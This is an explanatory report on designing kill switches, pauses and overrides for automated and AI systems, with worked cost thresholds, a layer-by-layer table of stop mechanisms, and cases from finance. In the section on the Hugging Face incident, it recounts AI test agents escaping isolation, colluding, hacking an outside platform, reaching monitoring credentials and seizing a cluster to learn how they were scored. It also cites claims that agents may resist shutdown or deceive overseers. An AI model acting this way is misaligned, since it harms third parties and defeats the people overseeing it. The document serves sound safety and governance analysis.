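# Kill switches and human override for automated decision systems: design, legitimacy and the power of whoever holds the switch

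## What a kill switch does and what its designers must decide

A kill switch is any technical or legal means of quickly stopping all or a large part of an automated system. Refineries and chemical plants routinely use safety systems that shut a process down when instruments detect a hazardous condition. Lawmakers have recently proposed kill switches for artificial intelligence, and some of the proposals would let government officials order the shutdown, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

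Governments have not decided whether they want a kill switch. On 10 September 2026, Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them". Four days later, Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reported that the British government had rejected calls for a switch. By then the US Commerce Department had forced what amounted to a worldwide shutdown of the AI company Anthropic's two newest models (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

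Much of the worry concerns automated institutions, which are organisations or public functions where rule-based software or AI agents make and carry out the routine decisions. A modest existing example is SolarAPP+, a web-based tool that checks designs for rooftop solar panels against the building code. The U.S. Department of Energy's *SolarAPP+ Rips Red Tape Off Approval Process for Rooftop Solar Panels* (2022) reports that local governments can use it to approve permits instantly, where the paperwork once could take weeks. By December 2023, 160 communities in ten states were using it, according to the department's *160 Communities Now Automating Solar Permitting with SolarAPP+*. A Houston building official quoted on the tool's own website recalls going from nine days to one.

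### Stopping, pausing and overriding

The most familiar kill switch is the emergency stop button on a machine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets international rules for it in the standard *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must override every other function without impairing protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, and it must stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting it must not restart the machine.

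ISO also requires a design that lets the worker decide to press the button without considering what will follow. Engineers therefore have to consider the consequences beforehand and choose a safe state, the condition in which a stop leaves the system, so that the stop itself does little harm. Some parts may have to stay on. For example, a magnetic chuck grips a piece of metal while the machine works on it, and the piece could fly loose if the chuck switched off.

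A pause is a stop designed to end at a set time or through a set procedure. For example, US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. A fall of 20% at any time closes the markets for the rest of the day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes these figures in *Stock market circuit breakers*. On 9 March 2020, a 7% fall within minutes of the opening triggered the first market-wide halt since 1997, and a second halt followed three days later, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* Trading resumes automatically after a 15-minute halt unless somebody intervenes, whereas a machine stays off after an emergency stop until somebody restarts it.

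An override is a human decision that replaces one decision of a system that keeps running. For example, benefits software might cut off a claimant because her reported income has doubled. A caseworker who sees from the payslip that the employer paid two months' wages at once can restore her benefit without changing anyone else's claim. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, distinguishes overriding a system from stopping it. One clause covers a human overseer's ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system, and the next covers a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

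The holder of a switch is the person or body with the legal authority or practical ability to order or carry out a stop. For the machine, that is whoever is within reach of the button. In larger systems, different people can hold the legal authority and the technical control. For example, an official may have the right to order a stop while an engineer at another company has the only password. Feldgoise and colleagues call the people with technical control "intervention owners" and point out that they may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

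### Two errors

Suppose a city issues all its building permits by software. The program compares each application with the building code and grants or refuses it within minutes. The city charter lets the mayor suspend the program in an emergency. While the program is off, the mayor's staff decide applications by hand.

An update makes the program misread the flood map and approve basements in streets that flood. If the mayor lets it run, that is a missed stop, a failure to halt a system that somebody should have halted. On another day the program approves three times its usual number of permits. The mayor suspects a fault and suspends it, but the surge came from a new housing subsidy. That is a wrongful stop, a halt that the facts did not justify, whether through error, bias or corruption. During the suspension, builders stand idle, and families who have sold one house wait for permission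 to build the next.

The mayor cannot see directly whether the program is broken, so she must decide how many warning signs are enough to stop it. Suppose the program goes wrong on 10 days in every 1,000. On a sensitive setting, a monitor raises the alarm on 9 of the 10 bad days and on 5% of the 990 good ones. If the mayor obeys every alarm, she misses one bad day and stops a healthy system about 50 times. On a stricter setting, the monitor catches only 6 of the bad days but raises false alarms on just 1% of the good ones, so wrongful stops drop to about 10 and missed stops rise to four. Unless the monitor itself changes, any setting that reduces one error increases the other. Because faults are rare, most stops are wrongful on either setting.

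How strict she should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the chance, given the warning signs, that the program is broken. Let *H* be the net harm that a stop would prevent if it is broken, and *C* the cost of a stop if it is not. Stopping is the better bet when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a needless day's suspension costs the city $20,000 and a day of bad permits costs $180,000 to undo, she should stop the system once she thinks a fault is 10% likely. The formula also explains ISO's rule about the button. If engineers make *C* very small by designing a good safe state, the threshold drops towards zero and the worker can press the button before checking whether anything is wrong.

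Other design choices also reduce one of the same two errors at the risk of increasing the other. ISO defines a protective shroud, a guard that makes it harder to press the button by accident, but a guard that is too stiff will slow somebody who means to press it. A rule that the city council must countersign the mayor's order would prevent some foolish suspensions and delay some necessary ones. Only better information reduces both errors at once, which is a good reason to fund monitoring before switches.

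With AI systems, *C* is often large. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the broader a stop, the more collateral damage it may do. *C* and *H* may also fall on different people. A company that shuts down its own product immediately loses revenue and customers, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on strangers. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" to use a switch, even when one is trivial to build. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, added that the people in charge might have to decide before they have all the information.

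*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why the first defences against an out-of-control AI system might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. The paper adds that a capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, so a designer should not treat them as independent accidents. It focuses on the last resort, cutting the electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both swiftly and lawfully. On this evidence, failing to stop a system when necessary is a serious danger even where everybody assumes that a switch exists.

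### Why the switch is a form of power

Now suppose the council bought the permit software because officials used to do favours. The program applies the same rules to the mayor's brother-in-law as to everyone else. It limits what the mayor can do, but the charter gives the mayor the power to turn it off.

She can do this without falsifying any files. She declares an emergency, the program stops, and the applications go to her own staff, who can hurry some along and lose others. An override would have attached her name to a particular case, but a suspension covers the whole city and looks impartial, and she can defend it as caution. Outsiders may be unable to distinguish it from the honest mistake about the housing subsidy. When a system constrains officials, an official who can stop it can also escape the constraint, and may gain from doing so in ways that have nothing to do with safety (the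 section "How a switch gives its holder power" covers the corrupt uses).

Taking the switch away from the mayor would not solve the problem, because nobody in the city could then override the program when it misreads the flood map. Treating everyone alike does not make the software neutral, since people write and update its rules. Still, fear of the switch itself is part of the American debate, as in the Washington Examiner opinion piece titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

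### The parts of an AI system

The city's program so far follows fixed rules. If the city replaced it with AI, the core of the new system would be a model, a program that turns inputs (the plans of a house) into outputs (a list of breaches of the building code). Developers usually create a model by having computers learn from data. The model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

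Running a finished model to get an answer is called inference. Colgan and colleagues use "serving" to mean running a model in active use, and note that this takes far less computing power than training it. More places could therefore run a dangerous model than could have made it, and those places are smaller and less visible.

Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface), a channel between programs, and the servers send back answers. The developer can cut off a customer by closing that channel. But if the model has open weights, meaning the developer has published them for anyone to download, closing the channel does not affect the downloaded copies.

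An agent is an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives this definition. It uses "AI system" only for the whole assembly of a model and other components, such as a user interface and content filters. A switch may act on any of these parts. Nitzberg, quoted in Hall, compares a kill switch to one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory, but for AI he called the idea "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

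### The decisions in order

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. A designer has to answer those questions and several more, and the order matters because early answers limit later ones. If the permit program runs only on a supplier's computers, for example, the supplier holds a switch in practice, whatever the charter says.

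1. Where the stop acts. The city could close the web page that takes applications, cut the power to the servers, or declare that permits from the program are no longer valid. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of them, that will halt the incident.

2. The trigger, which is the event or finding that permits or causes a stop. It can be a number, as on the stock exchange, or somebody's judgement. The designer also has to plan for the hours afterwards, including what happens to half-finished applications and who may restart the program.

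3. How the system responds. A program with fixed rules will not mind. Bengio and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals, and they want operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent by means that it cannot tamper with.

4. Override of single cases. If clerks can correct a wrong refusal the same afternoon, the mayor has less reason to suspend everything. This works only if the clerks have the time and the standing to disagree with the software.

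5. Who may hold the switch. Candidates in the city include the mayor, the council, a judge and the supplier. At national level the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would oblige developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to shut their products down.

6. Limits on the holder. A stop order, meaning a legally binding instruction to halt or restrict a system, can carry a sunset, a date on which it lapses unless somebody renews it. The charter can also demand threshold authorisation, so that at least *k* of *n* holders must agree before a stop takes effect. Constitutions have long experience of this problem with emergency powers, the exceptional powers that a constitution or statute gives the executive for a crisis.

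7. Review. Somebody other than the mayor has to establish afterwards whether the facts justified the suspension, and for that the city must preserve the program's logs and the mayor's stated reasons from the day of the order. The reviewer should also look at the days on which the alarm sounded and the mayor did nothing, because a missed stop leaves no order for anyone to challenge.

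## Choosing where in the system the stop acts

An AI agent depends on electricity, chips, a cloud account, a network connection, a server that runs the model, a channel through which users reach it, and the passwords and digital keys (credentials) that let it into other systems. Taking away any one of these stops the agent, at least where it is currently running. Different people control each of them, and other work depends on them too, so whoever designs the stop also decides who must carry it out and who else will lose service.

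Feldgoise and colleagues describe narrow and broad options at every level. A network operator can block a single address or cut the links between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table below divides the system into seven layers. Its times are rough estimates, measured from when the person in control decides to act.

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it works | What else it stops | What escapes |
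|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data centre | The data centre's operator; the electricity company controls only the grid supply | Minutes for the operator; much longer for officials who need a court order | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings; sites with backup power, if only the grid supply stops |
| Chip | The data centre's operator; under a licensing scheme, whoever issues the licences | Minutes by hand; days or weeks if a licence has to run out | Every job on those chips | Copies on other chips |
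| Cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes | The customer's other work in that account | Copies with another cloud company or on private machines |
| Network | The operator of the local network, or an internet provider | Minutes | All other traffic on the blocked connection | Anything the system does inside its own network |
| Model server | The developer, or another company that hosts the model | Minutes for the copies it knows about | Every customer's use of that model | Forgotten copies and copies held by others |
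| User access | The company that hosts the model | Seconds to minutes | The blocked users' legitimate work | A blocked user who opens a new account |
| Agent credentials | The organisation that issued them | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that share the same credentials | An agent that has credentials from somewhere else |

Blocking a user or a credential is quick and precise, but a determined person or a capable agent may find another way in. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything running there, including the work of its other users. Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that different incidents need different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the criminal's internet address or close the account. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several broader stops may be needed at once, and the owners of those mechanisms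 have to coordinate. Before giving an order, somebody has to find out where the incident is coming from, who owns the right mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that the stop worked.

No software runs without power, but disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to know which building to cut off. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody has identified. If the company that runs the system will not act, they see the courts as the realistic route.

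Cutting the network contains a system without halting it. The system can still damage anything on its side of the cut, but investigators can still examine the machines and their logs. A stop at the user layer is only as precise as the provider's knowledge of its users. For example, Small Wars Journal reported that Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June 2026 began as an order to cut off only foreign nationals, but the company could not check nationality at scale.

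### Switches for single agents

Software companies already sell stops for the narrowest layer. MuleSoft, owned by the business software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. According to Scribner, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes two related tools. A circuit breaker automatically halts an agent that passes a set limit, such as how much text it may process. A "control tower" traces what agents do and revokes their permissions when they break a policy. ServiceNow, Covasant and Zenity sell the second kind.

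These tools limit the disruption from a false alarm. If the city in the earlier example used a separate agent to read flood maps, a clerk could halt that agent and send only the flood cases to human staff.

These controls work only on agents that somebody has connected to them, and an organisation can revoke only the credentials it issued. The claim that MuleSoft's kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it comes from MuleSoft itself. Many agents are also invisible to the people whose networks they use. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer's complaint that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". He was speaking in support of the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill of 15 September 2026 under which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for controlling agents.

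### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board when they should have been working in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

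The investigators agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or its response. The dates when OpenAI learned things therefore come mostly from its own technical report, which METR did not check.

OpenAI controlled the test runs and could have ended them at any time. It also had the earliest warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later, on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI largely agrees. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could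 have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should" have.

OpenAI tried a narrower stop. On 5 July, after a shared software service had crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. The repair had closed one route, but the model still in use was good at finding others. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so they chose a narrow stop without information that would have supported a broader one.

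A complete network cut on 5 July would probably have protected Hugging Face, since the agents had to cross the internet to reach it. It would also have delayed other research, some of which needed to fetch software or web pages. Weaker network controls were already in place that day, and the agents later got past them. OpenAI made such a cut on 20 July, when it initially denied all outbound network access to this kind of research workload.

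Hugging Face controlled only its own systems. It detected the intrusion, cut off access on 13 July, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Three days later, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it still did not know which model had attacked it. Its stop ended the break-in at Hugging Face but did not affect the agents' activity inside OpenAI, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. The attack had already eased before Hugging Face acted. A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

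A government switch at the power or cloud layer would have come too late. Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents a week before OpenAI realized, on 20 July, that they were its own. Until then, even an official with full legal authority to cut OpenAI's electricity would have had no reason to do so.

After OpenAI understood what had happened, it still took more than a week to stop the models completely, even though it had never published them and they ran on systems it operated itself. It began ending the test runs after the alarm on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference with the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

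The agents had also reached some of the defences. Axios reports that the 956 stored secrets they could read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A stop that runs on the same cluster and under the same administrator account as the agents may fail when somebody needs it. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

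OpenAI is also building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on the July tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after studying the attack. On 27 June the test carried on by default, but under the new rules staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

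### Why nobody can recall open weights

OpenAI could lock its model away because it held the weights. Once a developer's weights have been published or stolen, other people can run copies without the developer, so a stop order addressed to the developer can halt only its own service.

When Hugging Face responded to the attack, its staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the material to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. No AI provider could have prevented this, which helped the defenders here, but an attacker could have run the same model just as freely. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

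Some stops still work against an open model. Websites can take down the file, which slows its spread. Large models need expensive hardware, which many users rent, and a cloud company can close a renter's account if it knows what the renter is running. An internet provider can block an address. Organisations under attack can revoke the credentials an agent is using against them, as Hugging Face did. Each of these measures stops only some of the copies or prevents only some of the harm, and a developer can keep a switch that works on every copy only until it publishes the model.

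Below all of these layers is the chip, which every copy needs, whoever runs it.

### How a chip licence would work

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and co-authors, explains why regulators might prefer to act on hardware. Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can keep them from a particular buyer, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Computing power is also easy to measure, report and verify. The paper discusses using it to enforce rules as well as to monitor development.

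At present, somebody in the data centre has to switch a chip off. Two proposals from early 2024 would make a chip's operation depend on a licence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, linked the licence to export controls (CNAS, 2024). Sastry and co-authors made the other proposal, which HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* summarises as an extra processor holding a certificate that a regulator would periodically renew and could revoke.

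1. The manufacturer adds a small security processor to the chip. It stores the chip's identity number and the licensing authority's public key, with which it can check the authority's digital signature but cannot forge one.

2. The authority writes a certificate containing the chip's identity number, the conditions of use and an expiry date. It signs the certificate with a private key that nobody else has.

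3. When the chip starts, and at intervals afterwards, the security processor checks the signature, the identity number and the date. If they are valid, the chip runs normally.

4. Before the certificate expires, the owner applies for another. The authority checks that the owner has kept to the conditions, for example that the chip is still in the country named on its export licence, and signs a renewal.

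5. To stop the chip, the authority withholds the renewal. After the expiry date, the security processor blocks further work.

An expiry date takes effect without any message to the chip, so an owner cannot escape it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The chip does need a clock that the owner cannot turn back. A revocation order would act sooner than an expiry date, but only if it reached the chip.

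Shorter licences let the authority stop a chip sooner, but they also cause more chips to stop by mistake when the authority's own computers fail. If licences last 30 days and the authority decides to stop a chip at a random moment, it will wait 15 days on average and 30 at worst. The agents in the Hugging Face case needed only three days for their attack. One-day licences would cut the average wait to 12 hours. But suppose the authority's computers fail for a day, and owners renew at the last moment on dates spread evenly over the month. About one chip in 30 would stop for no good reason if licences last 30 days, and every chip would if they last one day. In this simple form, the licence also applies to the chip rather than the model, so a hospital's software on the same chip would stop too.

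Owners will physically possess the chips and may try to defeat the check. CNAS distinguishes settings in which owners are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, which require different defences. An owner who must hide any tampering from inspectors is easier to stop than a government that can take chips apart in its own laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such well-resourced attackers among the problems that still need research. One later design would spread thousands of small licence checks across each chip, so that defeating a single part would not get an attacker past all of them.

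Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, argued that such mechanisms could be costly for American chipmakers and make their products less competitive, and that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing. That worry would make American chips even less competitive, because a foreign buyer has good reason to prefer a chip that Washington cannot switch off. If another country sells one, the licence will cover a shrinking share of the world's chips. Scribner reports CNAS's answer that the countries with access to these chips would need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge ones include the mechanism.

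Parts of the technology are already in mass production. In December 2024, CNAS gave the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that lets them run only legitimate operating systems and firmware (the basic software that controls a device's hardware). But Apple's module protects the customer against thieves and intruders, whereas a licensing module would have to resist tampering by the customer.

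The operating licence was still a proposal in September 2026, when Scribner attributed it to CNAS and reported CNAS's view that existing versions of the technology would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among its measures for data centres, along with limits on the connections between chips, which would make it harder to combine many chips for one large job.

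Actual chip rules have concentrated on who may buy or rent computing power. In January 2026 the US government reopened a way for the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under licence, while members of Congress showed growing interest in restricting cloud access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called these mixed signals. Later that year, the American Action Forum described export controls as having expanded to cover remote cloud services. A rule on cloud access provides a kind of stop, since the cloud company can close the account, but a seller who exports a chip under licence has no means of turning it off after delivery.

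A licensing law would therefore be unable to reach a large stock of chips at first. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates for exported chips, as an extra precaution for planned sales to places where the risk of smuggling is high. Chips without a suitable security processor would keep working until their owners replaced them.

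## Setting the trigger and planning what follows a stop

At whichever layer a stop acts, something has to set it off. An automatic trigger compares a measurement with a limit that somebody chose beforehand and halts the system without asking anyone. Other triggers need judgement, so a person looks at the evidence and decides. Automatic triggers are faster and treat everyone alike, but they react only to what they measure. A person can recognise a fault that nobody foresaw, but may also hesitate, or give in to the company whose revenue is at stake. (The section "Writing a legal power to stop AI systems" covers triggers in statutes.)

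### How likely the harm must be

Let *L* be the whole loss that a stop would prevent if the danger is real, *p* the probability that it is real, and *C* the cost of stopping, which arises either way. Stopping is the better bet when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

This is a shorter form of the mayor's rule for the permit program. Her *H* was the harm minus the cost of the stop, so *L* = *C* + *H*, and the threshold is still 10%.

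Suppose a faulty AI system that routes payments between banks could cause a loss of $10 billion, and shutting it down would cost $200 million. Whoever holds the switch should stop the system if the probability of that loss is above 2%. If the banks keep an older payment system ready as a fallback, and this cuts the cost of a stop to $50 million, the threshold drops to 0.5%. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss from letting the system run is $100 million, so stopping it is worthwhile only with the fallback.

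The formula assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If the stop can't reach half the copies of a harmful model, it might prevent only $5 billion of the loss, and the 2% threshold would double to 4%.

Suppose that so many shops and hospitals depend on the payment system that a shutdown would cost $12 billion. The holder should then leave it running even if the danger is certain. The company that runs the system can make the same calculation, so the threat of a shutdown gives it no reason to be careful. A regulator who wants a credible switch should therefore insist on a fallback before the system becomes indispensable. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of AI failure to within half a percentage point, but the cost of a stop is easier to estimate, and designers can reduce it in advance.

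### Knight Capital

Finance has the best-documented experience with automatic stops and with what happens when they are missing. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

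Knight had installed new code on seven of eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on. When orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server kept sending trades without counting the shares it had already bought or sold, because Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old function. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

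Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

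Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to block certain orders before they reached the market, including orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight's monitoring screen measured positions only after the trades had gone through. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies that lost too much money. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

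Human judgement alone would have been too slow at Knight. At Knight's rate of loss, the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to check a severe alert would have cost about $300 million. When harm builds up this fast, the software should stop before people investigate.

### Halting a whole market

Automatic triggers need a limit, and American exchanges have changed theirs repeatedly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and industry advisers, traces the history. The first rule, from 1988, set its limits in points on the Dow Jones index, and the first limit was a fall of 250 points, then equal to 12%. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that even a higher limit of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. The market hit that limit on 27 October, and SEC staff later found little evidence of the kind of strain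 that would have justified a halt.

The exchanges responded to a halt that looked unnecessary by raising the first limit to 10%. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without triggering the breaker, then rebounded within minutes. After that crash, the exchanges adopted the present limits of 7%, 13% and 20% in 2012.

A limit can also become outdated while the number stays the same. A breaker on South Korea's main share index halts trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8%. By mid-July 2026, it had done so 13 times since 2000, including seven times that year, according to Financial News (2026). Five of those seven halts came after the end of May, when new funds that magnify the price moves of two large chipmakers entered the market. On 6 November, The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported the tenth halt of the year.

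South Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which suspends computerised program trading for five minutes when index futures (contracts on the index's future value) move by 5% for at least a minute. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) counted 49 sidecars on the main index by late September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. The rule dates from 2001, and Im points out that it does not distinguish well between a real disruption and a brief imbalance between buyers and sellers.

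The American circuit breaker got its main test in March 2020, when 7% falls in the S&P 500 halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on the 16th, which came after one second. As planned, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading. At CME, the main futures exchange, staff heard about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during the four delays.

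The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because nobody can observe the same four days without the halts, and the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the limit, and suggests in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it "probably would have been fine" without the halts.

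### Whether traders rush to sell

Because the limits are public, investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell just before the market reaches one. Their selling pushes prices closer to the limit and frightens other investors. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's circuit breaker seemed to produce this effect within days. From 1 January 2016, a fall of 5% halted trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the market reached the first limit. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell and prices reached the second limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday, the market was open for only 29 minutes, according to Cendrowski's *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes* (2016). The authorities suspended the breaker from the next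 day. Their spokesman denied that it was the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

American exchanges had already had the same problem, with almost the same two limits that China later chose. In October 1997, the market reopened after the first halt and within 24 minutes fell to the second limit, about 7%, which closed it for the day. Many people in the industry came to believe that the limits had been too low and too close together, and that the threat of a full-day closure had encouraged selling.

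Statistical evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. Wong, Kong and Li, in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found it in detailed Chinese price data from the two days of halts. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker to predict that price swings and trading will increase as a halt approaches, and that sharp falls will become more likely. According to Vereckey, they found this pattern in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. But bad news also increases trading and price swings, so the pattern does not by itself prove that the breaker caused them.

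The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found the opposite of a magnet effect just before the March 2020 halts, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group noted that on all four days the index fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%, although it came within a percentage point on 16 March. The group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20% limit, which investors have most reason to fear because it closes the market for the day.

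The effect therefore seems most likely when the limit is close to ordinary daily movements and the stop is long. Chen recommends setting wider limits in markets that normally fluctuate more, and triggering stops based on direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of price alone.

The same could happen to the city's permit program. Suppose it suspends itself whenever it approves three times the usual number of permits in a day. Builders who hear that the count has reached 2.8 times the usual number will hurry to apply before the suspension, and their applications may trigger it. The city could instead check a random sample of approvals by hand and suspend the program if too many breach the building code. It could also keep the first suspension short and announce when it will end.

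A short pause causes little disruption, so an automatic trigger can start it on weak evidence. A long shutdown causes more and calls for a person who can weigh evidence that the trigger does not measure. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require developers to be able to slow a system down, suspend it or shut it off. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says companies that want such controls should decide in advance when, how and at what level to use them. Automatic limits also give the mayor fewer opportunities to suspend the program for her own purposes, but whoever sets the limits gains some of that power.

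### Planning for the hours afterwards

McEachran warns that shutting down an AI system could disrupt an organisation's daily work, so organisations need a plan for it. The plan begins with the safe state, which is how the service operates while the system is off. For a stock exchange, this is a queue. During the March 2020 trading halts, the exchange company Cboe continued to accept most new orders and held them until trading resumed. A city could likewise accept and date applications without deciding them. A benefits office could not just stop paying, so its safe state might be to continue each claimant's last confirmed payment.

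While the system is stopped, a fallback does its work. Human staff can take over, but if the program decides 300 applications a day and the staff can manage 50, the backlog grows by 250 each day the stop lasts. Returning to an earlier version of the software is quicker, but it is safe only if somebody has tested that version under present conditions. During Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old function active on those servers too, and they began to make the same mistake as the eighth server.

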